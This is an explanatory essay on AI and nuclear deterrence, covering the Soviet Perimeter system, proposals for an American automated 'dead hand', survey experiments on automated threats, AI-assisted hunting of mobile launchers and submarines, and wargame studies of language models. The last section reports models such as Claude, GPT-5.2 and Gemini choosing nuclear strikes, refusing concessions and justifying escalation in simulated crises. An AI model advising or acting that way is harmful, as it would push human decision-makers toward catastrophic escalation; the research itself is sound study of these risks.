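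### Doomsday machines and threats left to chance

The American strategist Herman Kahn took this idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device that could destroy all human life, buried deep underground and connected through a computer to sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory, the computer would set it off. Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. His doomsday machine meets most of these criteria, but he rejected it as uncontrollable, since a single failure would kill everyone and nobody could stop it.

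In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described a way to make a threat believable without making war certain, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". If two climbers are roped together and one wants something from the other, a threat to jump is hard to believe because both would die. But the one making the threat can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in before that happens.

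Suppose two states dispute something worth 10 to the first and 20 to the second, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The first state should give way once resisting carries more than a 1% risk of war, while the second is willing to run a risk of up to 2%. If the second state can create a risk between 1% and 2%, it wins the dispute, even though neither state would start a nuclear war on purpose.

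States can raise the risk of nuclear war by putting their missiles on high alert or by giving junior commanders the authority to launch, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. In both cases, a person still has to decide to fire. An automated launch system threatens a guaranteed response if the rival crosses a line, but it might also launch when the rival has not. That second possibility is a technical defect, yet it puts extra pressure on the rival in the kind of bargaining Schelling described.

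### How did Perimeter work?

The Soviet Union built the nearest thing to such a system in the 1980s. It was called Perimeter, and Western writers often call it Dead Hand. Accounts differ in detail, but those by Schwartz and Horowitz and in Horowitz's 2026 article give roughly this sequence:

1. Soviet leaders switched the system on, probably in a crisis in which they feared losing the ability to give orders.
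2. Sensors that measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system tried to contact the leadership.
4. If nobody answered, the system transferred launch authority to officers in a protected bunker.
5. Rockets carrying radio transmitters took off and sent the launch order to the remaining nuclear forces.

Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The most important uncertainty is whether the officers in the bunker had to approve a launch. If they did, Perimeter was mainly a form of pre-delegation, and the machine only determined when their authority began. Some accounts describe a launch directly after the loss of contact, with no mention of the officers, which would make Perimeter a fully automated response. Viktor Yesin, who commanded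 Russia's land-based missiles in the 1990s, has said that the system still works and that Russia has improved it.

A secret system is a poor deterrent, yet the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. The Western public learned of it only in 1993, when Bruce Blair described it, though American intelligence may have known more. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) had already satirized this mistake with a Soviet doomsday machine that deters nobody because Moscow has not announced it yet.

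Perimeter may have done more to calm the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who expects an American strike to kill the whole government has a strong reason to launch on the first warning. If retaliation will follow anyway, the leader can wait to learn whether the warning is real. In the earlier example, this assurance could raise a government's response threshold from 1% towards the 20% of a government with well-hidden submarines. Perimeter also required actual explosions, so test data on a screen or sunlight on clouds could not have triggered it.

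This is a good argument, but nobody has shown that a Soviet leader ever waited because of Perimeter. Leaders also had to judge when to switch the system on, and software could mislead them in that decision too. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it mostly data that confirmed their fears, and its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

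### The call for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who both taught nuclear strategy to American officers, proposed that the United States might need a system of its own. Their paper, Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, starts by arguing that leaders have less time to decide how to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine's missile about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might give even less warning and could destroy the communications a president needs to order a response.

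Lowther and McGiffin considered four ways to deal with how little time the United States would have to respond to an attack. It could make its forces better able to survive a surprise attack, such as by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could place its own weapons close to its rivals, so that they had as little time as Americans did and would perhaps agree to limits. The fourth option was an AI system that detected an attack, chose among responses the president had approved in advance, and ordered the launch.

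They returned to the idea five years later in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. In their proposal, a new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. When the system detected an attack, it would show the president the chosen response that fitted it best in manual mode, or carry out that response in automatic mode. During a crisis the president could switch to automatic and tell the adversary. Several programs of different design would each have to detect the attack, and people would step in if the results differed.

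The proposal's one real strength is that a president would decide calmly and in advance. American presidents do not take part in the regular exercises for nuclear war, and a real attack might leave them less than ten minutes to decide. But planning ahead would have the same benefit without an automatic mode.

Most of the replies were hostile. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, argued that an American dead hand should stay out of consideration. According to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), Horowitz cited automation bias as an objection. The objection applies to the manual mode too, since a president might find it hard to reject a response already on the screen. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, admitted that the interest had been mostly critical and said the provocative title was meant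 to draw readers.

Lowther and McGiffin's argument was more cautious than its title. They wrote that AI was "no panacea" and that a program cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as it can with Go. They said they were more concerned about the shrinking time for decisions than about which option Washington chose.

Lowther and McGiffin compare the proposed American system to Perimeter, but Perimeter waited until bombs had exploded and the leadership had stopped answering, which gave people more time. The American system would respond to incoming weapons, so it would rely on the kind of warning sensors that have produced false alarms. If the danger is that an attack kills the president before any order goes out, a system that waits for explosions would address it with less risk. So would arrangements for others to take command, backed by submarines that survive the attack. Launching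 faster helps only if the missiles themselves would be lost, a problem that Lowther and McGiffin's first option addresses directly.

### Russia invades Estonia: three experiments

Until recently nobody had tested whether people find an automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain and reported them first in *Out of the Loop*, then in *Delegating Destruction* in January 2026. The first experiment surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, the second about 1,060 in February 2024, and the third 117 members of the House of Commons in October 2024.

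The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. All participants first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, but had not mentioned nuclear weapons. They then read a version with an explicit threat that Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. Half the participants in the public studies read that the threat relied on an ordinary order to the Russian military. The other half read that Russian AI would launch automatically if warning systems detected a NATO attack, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. The MPs read both versions of the nuclear threat in random order.

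In each version, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They also said whether Britain should cross it anyway. Their estimate measures whether the threat is credible, and their answer about Britain measures whether it works.

| Participants | Chance that Russia carries out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Chance of an accidental launch |
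|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher if automated | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% without automation | About 13 points higher if automated |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher if automated | No significant difference | Higher if automated |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points fewer would defy it if automated | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

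The first study used the strongest wording, telling participants that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies because a real system might include an override. The effect on the public's willingness to back down then became too uncertain to confirm, although the automated threat still seemed more credible.

The MPs' answers do not fit the theory well. A machine is supposed to make people back down by convincing them that the threat is real, yet the MPs thought a nuclear launch about equally likely with or without the machine, and some of them still backed down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and chose to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought it easier to explain a retreat to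 voters if the threat was unprecedented. Either could be true, but neither is the argument that a machine removes doubt, and the first is closer to the argument that it adds doubt.

Nine percentage points among 117 MPs is only about ten people. The MPs saw both versions, so they could easily tell which feature was being tested, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which this rarely changed results much. All three studies also assured participants that the system was switched on, which a government could not learn so easily in a real crisis.

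Making the threat explicit had a clearer effect than automating it. In the first study, 35% of participants given the vague warning thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56% of those given an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or human. Support for defying Russia fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour much higher defence spending and turn further against nuclear disarmament, reactions that can begin a spiral. Automation did not add significantly to these reactions, perhaps because they were already strong.

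In the experiments, Russia is an aggressor that uses automation to keep what it has taken. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that Perimeter was built to answer an attack, but a government could use a similar system to stop others from helping its victim. Sceptics reply that nuclear blackmail usually fails. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back. If automation made such threats more effective, it would strengthen deterrence for whoever used it but could also make invasions more attractive. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia for its large arsenal, its history of nuclear threats and its earlier use of a partly automated launch system. They also note that Russia, unlike the United States, Britain, France and China, has not pledged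 to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

### How much accident risk is worth accepting?

Even if automation deters attacks, a government has to weigh this benefit against the added risk of an accidental launch. Suppose the risk of a deliberate nuclear attack is 0.5% a year and automation would cut it to 0.3%. Automation would then lower the total risk only if it raised the yearly risk of an accidental launch by less than about 0.2 percentage points.

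These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the calculation shows how reliable the machine would have to be. A risk of 0.2% a year means an average of one accidental launch every 500 years. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk was lower than that, a government would need about 1,500 years of operation without an accident. Engineers can test the machine much faster with simulated attacks, but they would have to guess what a real attack looks like.

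The possible benefit is also limited. If missile submarines have already convinced a rival that retaliation is likely, the yearly risk of a deliberate attack might be only 0.05%. A perfect automated system could then lower that risk by at most 0.05 percentage points, and an accident risk that small would cancel the gain. This calculation treats an accident and a deliberate attack as equally bad, which may overstate the case against automation if an accident involved one missile and the other side believed the apology.

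The sums get worse when the rival automates as well, because each country is then exposed to errors in both systems. Suppose that each machine adds an accident risk of 0.15%, and that each country's machine reduces only the risk of an attack on that country. One country's yearly risks are then:

| Who automates | Deliberate attack | Accident in its own system | Accident in the rival's system | Total |
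|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| This country only | 0.3% | 0.15% | 0 | 0.45% |
| The rival only | 0.5% | 0 | 0.15% | 0.65% |
| Both | 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.6% |

Whatever the rival does, this country lowers its own risk by automating. The rival can reason the same way, and both end up with a 0.6% risk, higher than when they started. Even complete trust would not persuade them to hold back, as it would in the Stag Hunt, because a country does better by automating even if it is sure that its rival won't. Both countries gain from automation only if each machine adds a risk of less than 0.1%, half the limit when only one country automates. The figures in the table also depend on the two machines failing independently, but a launch by one could set off the other.

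### Would a rival believe it, and would a leader want it?

An automated threat deters only if the rival knows about the machine and thinks it may be on. A leader can announce a system that doesn't exist or that has a hidden off switch, and satellite photographs will not show whether the claim is true. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could demonstrate the system, or stake its reputation on public and private statements. They argue that even a doubtful claim could help. Suppose the rival sees a 20% chance that the leader would personally carry out the threat, and a 30% chance that the machine is on. If the machine is certain to launch when on, the rival would put the chance of a launch at 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%, compared with 20% without the machine.

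An override makes the machine safer, since a person can stop a mistaken launch. But a rival who knows of the override will expect the leader to use it, and so will doubt that the threat would be carried out. A machine without an override is more convincing, but it cannot correct a mistake about what has happened. In the Estonian scenario, it might have to determine within minutes whether aircraft near the border were attacking or training. Two governments could also commit themselves at the same time, each expecting the other to yield, and then neither could turn back.

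In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) disputes the common view, which goes back to Schelling, that states make their threats effective by giving up the freedom to back down. He argues that they prefer to keep that freedom so they can avoid wars they don't want, which helps explain why crises almost never turn into inadvertent wars. Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, fits his argument fairly well because Soviet leaders had to switch it on and, by most accounts, officers were still part of the launch sequence even if the leaders were dead.

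A leader who expects to die in the first strike may think differently. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes crisis games run by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, in which players faced a possible collapse of their nuclear command. Some gave launch authority to officers at the missile sites. But in many games, players wanted to hand the decision entirely to algorithms, usually without working out how to do so before the crisis ended. This is weak evidence about presidents, because players risk nothing by giving up control in a game, but it suggests that leaders would be most tempted to automate when they fear losing their nuclear command.

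Horowitz similarly concludes that the more confident a government is that it can retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. The governments with the most to gain from an automated threat are therefore those with small or exposed arsenals.

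## Does AI make nuclear forces look vulnerable to a first strike?

An arsenal's vulnerability depends mostly on whether a rival can find it, and AI may make it easier to find. Nuclear deterrence needs weapons that can survive an attack. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the political scientist Daryl Press gives three reasons why survival has been fairly easy to ensure: nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, they are hard to intercept once launched, and they are so destructive that an attacker could not risk missing even a few.

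Suppose an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 50 missile launchers. Its chance of destroying all 50 is only about 8%. At 99% per launcher, that chance rises to about 61%. Against ten launchers, 95% per launcher gives a 60% chance of destroying them all. Small arsenals therefore become vulnerable first when a rival's sensors improve.

States protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in strong shelters, hiding them and building many of them. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making both the shelters and the hiding less effective. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.

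More accurate missiles have made shelters such as silos less protective. Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its median miss distance, c. If a warhead can destroy a silo from up to r metres away, its chance of doing so is 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²), leaving aside malfunctions. When r is 180 metres, halving c from 180 to 90 metres raises that chance from 50% to 94%. Press estimates that two American warheads aimed at a Russian silo had a 79% chance of destroying it in 1985 and would have a 96% chance today.

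This improvement came mostly from better guidance instruments and has little to do with AI. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, two MIT researchers, accepted the point about accuracy in a 2018 exchange of letters with Lieber and Press, but noted that governments had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. That is one reason governments also put weapons on trucks, submarines and bombers. The argument about AI therefore mainly concerns forces that move and hide.

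### Hunting a missile on a truck

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to complete five steps before it drives away.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searching satellite and radar images of large areas | Tunnels, sheds, and gaps between satellite passes |
| Identify | Comparing a vehicle with known launchers | Decoys, camouflage, and a shortage of wartime examples |
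| Track | Joining sightings from several sensors into one route | Air defences that shoot down drones |
| Pass on | Turning the route into coordinates for a weapon | Jammed links, and the time commanders take to approve |
| Strike | Correcting the aim of some conventional weapons in flight | Distance, and nuclear missiles that cannot take new directions |

The last obstacle exists partly by design. Press explains that American nuclear weapons generally do not rely on outside signals for guidance, because an enemy might jam the signals or use them to hack the weapon.

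Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, analysts need 20 minutes to recognise it in an image, and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. By the time the missile arrives, the launcher could be anywhere within 33 kilometres of where it was photographed, an area of about 3,500 square kilometres. If AI cuts recognition time to one minute, the area shrinks to about 1,300 square kilometres. A nuclear warhead that destroys launchers within three kilometres covers only 28 square kilometres, so the attacker might need nearly 50 warheads for one launcher. Roads narrow the search, since a heavy truck cannot go everywhere. But most of the remaining delay is the missile's flight time, which better image analysis does not shorten. An armed drone already overhead would avoid that delay, if it could survive there.

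The chances of failure at each step also compound. If each of the five steps works 95% of the time, the whole sequence works 77% of the time, and about 11 of 50 launchers survive. If AI made finding, identifying and tracking perfect, about five would still survive. Horowitz points out that the attacker would also have to track all the launchers at once, perhaps across a very large country, while their crews tried to hide them.

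The record from before AI suggests that mobile missile launchers are hard to find and destroy. In 1991 American and allied aircraft flew more than a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and a later US Air Force survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any mobile launchers. Sensors are much better now, but the size of the country still matters. Lieber and Press studied how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads and concluded that its launchers were vulnerable. They admit in a footnote, as Ludvik (2017) notes in *Article Review 88*, that the result does not apply directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China.

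Much of the disagreement concerns radar satellites, which can see through cloud and darkness. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, questioned whether a proposed American network could continuously track China's DF-31 launchers, but thought their survival was not guaranteed against such a large American arsenal. *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis, found that cheap or existing countermeasures would probably keep radar satellites from seriously threatening mobile missiles. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, adds that other scholars underestimate the difficulty of tracking launchers because they implicitly assume that crews will operate them badly.

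Press objects to judging each sensor separately. The United States searches for launchers with many kinds of sensor at once, and it studies a rival's routes and habits in peacetime. AI should help most with this work, because it can combine scraps of data that mean little alone. In their reply to the 2018 letters, Lieber and Press accepted that countermeasures can work, but said rich countries could afford them more easily than poor countries could. On this evidence, North Korea has good reason to worry about its launchers, and Russia and China have much less reason to worry about theirs.

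### Hunting a submarine

Missile submarines are harder to find because radar and light do not travel far through seawater. Hunters rely mainly on sound. Alvin Saperstein, a critic of Lieber and Press, wrote in the same exchange that no improvement consistent with the known laws of physics could stop submarines from retaliating. Lieber and Press answered that at times during the Cold War the United States had followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

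Soviet leaders often did not know how well the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines. Press says that submarines are therefore "fail-deadly", because a breakthrough by the other side can make a country's safest weapons its most exposed without any sign that this has happened.

The Soviet case shows only that such a breakthrough is possible. Ludvik notes that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War evidence, which cannot show how vulnerable submarines are now. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) object in *New Era or New Error?* that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines are at risk.

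AI could help navies pick out a submarine's sound from ocean noise and decide where to search next. Horowitz describes a US Navy research programme, Task Force Ocean, that collected ocean data and tried to train software to track targets better than people can. Seabed sensors could also report submarines passing through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

But detecting a submarine once is much easier than following it. Suppose a sensor detects a submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour and then loses it. A day later, the submarine could be anywhere in about 150,000 square kilometres of open sea. If each underwater drone can detect it from up to five kilometres away, covering that area would take nearly 2,000 drones. Each would have to be quiet, run for a long time on a small battery, and report its detections even though radio hardly works underwater. Horowitz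 concludes that watching submarines closely would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

### AI can help the hider too

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may increase uncertainty in war instead of reducing it. A government can use AI to design decoys, generate false radio traffic and test its camouflage against the kind of software its rival probably uses.

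Suppose a country has 20 real launchers and 80 good decoys. The attacker's software recognises 95% of the launchers but also mistakes 10% of the decoys for launchers. It will pick out 27 targets, 19 of them real, and one launcher will escape. For a 90% chance of finding all 20, the software would have to recognise each launcher about 99.5% of the time. The attacker could make the software less selective to miss fewer launchers, but it would then accept more decoys, and the attacker would need more weapons. Schelling's warning systems involved the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

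The hider also influences what the attacker's software learns. If launchers use one set of roads in every peacetime exercise and another in a crisis, the software will have learned the wrong routes. Press replies that AI is good at finding faint patterns in noise and will improve as it learns from more recordings of submarines and launchers. The advantage may therefore shift back and forth between hider and attacker. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the means of hunting them as evolving together.

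Even if Geist is right, AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. Uncertainty should discourage an attacker, who has to expect to miss some weapons. But the defender does not know how much the attacker can see, so it may doubt that enough of its weapons would survive. Press notes that even people who doubt AI's value for finding nuclear forces accept that the countries operating them will be less sure those forces would survive.

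### Why belief matters more than capability

A government decides how to protect its weapons based on what it thinks a rival can do. In the earlier example, a government with well-hidden forces considered missing an attack 4 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, while one that expected to lose everything considered it 99 times as bad.

Now suppose the first government comes to believe there is a 10% chance that its rival's AI has secretly found its forces. Missing an attack is then 13.5 times as bad as responding to a false alarm (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 99). Its response threshold falls from 20% to about 7%. It would once have ignored an alarm with a 9% chance of being real, but now it would respond, even if the rival has found nothing.

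A state that fears a first strike can adopt launch on warning, which means launching its nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. The missiles then no longer have to survive an attack, but a false alarm could start a war. The state can also adopt pre-delegation, which gives lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. This allows retaliation even if a strike kills the leaders or cuts their communications. It also increases the number of people who could launch by mistake or because they have misread events nearby.

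Fear of losing a very fast conventional war could lead to the same policies. Horowitz thinks this argument has limits, since nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat and for decisions under pressure.

A frightened government might also put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft. This could help a country with few weapons, because craft that could stay out for months would be harder to catch in port or on a runway. But *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) warns that a government could send such a craft on patrol without having decided to use its weapon, and would then depend on the craft's software and radio link. In 2017 the US Army lost contact with a small drone in Arizona, and it flew more than 600 miles to Denver. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, though Horowitz notes some dispute about whether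 it exists and how close it is to deployment.

Countries that can afford them have safer ways to protect an arsenal. Press recommends mixing mobile weapons with weapons in strong shelters, which an attacker would have to defeat by different means. A government with both kinds has less reason to treat every ambiguous sign as an attack. Depp and Scharre likewise argue that the United States should answer new threats by strengthening its ability to retaliate, and that AI could help.

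A country that can find a rival's nuclear forces cannot easily calm the rival's fear of a first strike, even if it wants to. Lieber and Press point out that the United States will build better sensors and precise weapons for conventional war anyway, and that these also threaten nuclear forces. The security dilemma is severe because the same drone and software can look for an enemy's tanks or its nuclear launchers. Lieber and Press still advise the United States to improve its counterforce weapons, which they think could be extremely valuable if a country such as North Korea began to use nuclear weapons in a war. That may be good advice for such a war, but following it would give North Korea more reason to launch early.

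### Shared command systems

Many radars, satellites and communication lines serve both conventional and nuclear forces. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this "entanglement". An attacker might destroy a satellite because it helps the enemy shoot down conventional missiles. If the satellite also warns of nuclear attack, the enemy loses part of its warning system and may think a nuclear strike is next. Posen feared that conventional attacks on nuclear forces could cause this kind of inadvertent escalation.

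AI could make such a mistake more likely by choosing targets faster than people can check what else those targets do. A program set up to disrupt an enemy's air defences might rank a communications centre highly because so many messages pass through it. Some of those messages might be nuclear orders, but the program would not avoid the centre for that reason unless someone had programmed it to. Software could also prevent the mistake by checking every target against a list of nuclear sites, but the list would omit any site whose nuclear role the attacker did not know about.

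Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that attacks planned with AI on nuclear-related sites could provoke nuclear retaliation, and states, without giving details, that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. India did strike an air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but Indian officials denied attacking nuclear sites, and nobody has shown publicly that AI chose the target.

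A clearer test came in June 2025, when Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. American officials estimated that the attack destroyed about ten aircraft, including some that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so the case is weak evidence of how a country with only a few launchers would react.

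AI can create these dangers even when it is not part of a nuclear command system, which is the main point of *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). AI used in conventional forces can shorten the time for decisions, push leaders towards action with recommendations they cannot examine, and threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches does not address any of these effects.

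Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisited their article of two years earlier and judged that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They also reported modest progress on human control, since China had publicly agreed to the principle in November 2024. But the Pentagon was quickly adopting AI for planning and intelligence, and had used it for both in operations in Iran. SIPRI identifies these kinds of AI as a danger even outside nuclear systems.

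### Do confident states take fewer risks with AI?

Horowitz claims that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to risk escalation at machine speed. This holds only if other things are equal, and it links a state's beliefs about its forces to risky uses of AI, not to war itself.

The United States fits this pattern well. It has nuclear weapons on submarines, in silos and on bombers, and its officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in central nuclear tasks. In 2016 the general in charge of its bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, especially when it carried nuclear weapons.

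Russia does not fit the claim well. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has Perimeter, is developing Poseidon and has discussed uncrewed bombers. Horowitz suggests that Russia feels weaker than the United States in conventional forces and so expects to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This is plausible, but it explains Russian behaviour by perceived conventional weakness rather than by Russia's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

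Zatsepina offers a different explanation, based on Russian ideas of deterrence. The Russian word for it, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and suggests acting early to limit an opponent. Russian doctrine also tries to keep opponents unsure how Russia will respond. Western software built around Western habits might therefore misclassify a Russian warning as preparation for an attack, even if the software worked as designed. Zatsepina concludes that more AI will not bring more stability under present conditions. If Russia became fully confident in its forces, Horowitz's claim implies that it would take fewer risks with AI, whereas Zatsepina's account gives less reason to expect a change.

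China's history also fits the claim poorly. Press notes that for years it was the one nuclear power that accepted a vulnerable arsenal. Yet Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, writes that China kept its warheads apart from its missiles and that there was no evidence of pre-delegation. China has since expanded its arsenal greatly, which should make it more confident, but the Pentagon reports that it is also preparing to launch some missiles on warning. Neither policy tests the claim directly, because neither depends on AI. Johnson adds that authoritarian governments may also want automation because it keeps nuclear decisions within a small circle of trusted officials.

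Horowitz names North Korea and "even Pakistan" as countries that might find automation tempting. Pakistan has a small territory and a stronger neighbour, but there is no public evidence that it has given AI a role in launching weapons. North Korea is the most vulnerable of the five. Its 2022 law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command. "Automatically" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than software, but the law shows the kind of fear Horowitz has in mind.

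The evidence would count against him if a confident state automated its warning and launch systems anyway, perhaps because its rivals had done so, or if a vulnerable state had good AI for years but kept it away from nuclear decisions. Researchers would need evidence of how confident each government was before it made its choice. Otherwise they could explain any automation by saying that the government must have been afraid.

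Horowitz admits that there is not yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and they keep most of the relevant facts secret. Even if he is right about each state's own choices, what makes one state more confident can make another less so. For example, the United States could keep AI out of its own launch decisions but use it to find North Korean launchers, giving North Korea a reason to automate.

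## Do language models escalate in simulated crises?

Software can influence a crisis without controlling any weapons if commanders ask it for advice. Armed forces have begun to use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for planning. These models learn from huge collections of text. To find out what they might advise, researchers have put them in charge of imaginary governments and recorded what they did in a crisis.

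In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first studies of whether language models escalate in simulated crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the study's design. In each simulation, one model controlled eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Some simulations began in peace, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most.

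In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and 107 national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies.

### Payne's tournament

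Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in simulated crises between two imaginary nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two powers resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other has 347 warheads but a much larger army.

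In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal announced what the model would do, but the action could be different. Neither side saw the other's signal or action until both had chosen, so each had to act on a guess, as governments do in the Stag Hunt.

The models chose from a list of 30 actions, which Payne arranged on a numbered scale. Payne gave them descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

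| Level | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a small gesture of restraint |
| 0 | Returning all forces to where they started |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protests, sanctions and conventional attacks, up to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals and threats, including a test explosion |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, mostly on military targets |
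| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy the rival's cities |
| 1,000 | All-out nuclear war |

After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher level gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two levels was larger. A lead of five points ended the game. The program also added random accidents. When a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told that it was one.

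Both sides sent nuclear signals in 95% of the games. Claude reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use (450 or above) in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model chose, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up about 7% of choices.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Without one, the median of its highest escalation levels was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900, halfway between the two threats against cities. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. In one of these, a contest over mineral rights that ended on turn 15, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat",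 used a nuclear weapon and won.

Rivals seldom de-escalated after nuclear threats or strikes. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and the rival de-escalated after 25% of them. For actions at level 450 or above, he gives 18% in one place and 14% in another. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. But he does not report how often rivals de-escalated after conventional actions, so 25% might be higher or lower than usual. The games also began with one side cast as an aggressor, so they could not include crises that deterrence prevents altogether.

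In Payne's games, models that believed a rival's threats could still escalate. When Claude played against itself, the two sides rated each other's threats as highly credible, crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4 and finished the game by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for 40 turns without a nuclear strike. Each pair played only one game, so the results illustrate both outcomes but don't show how often each occurs.

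Payne also looked for the spirals that Jervis described. In one scenario, each side reads that the other is about to launch a nuclear attack. On turn 4 of a game against Gemini, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, "creating a classic security dilemma spiral", and it chose to de-escalate. Gemini also de-escalated in that game, which is a good outcome under the theory when both states are acting out of fear. But Claude then gradually escalated and apparently won.

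In another game against a copy of itself, Claude described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, arguing that backing down would show every rival that pressure works. A language model can evidently describe the security dilemma well and still follow the deterrence model. Both ideas are common in the writing on strategy that language models learn from.

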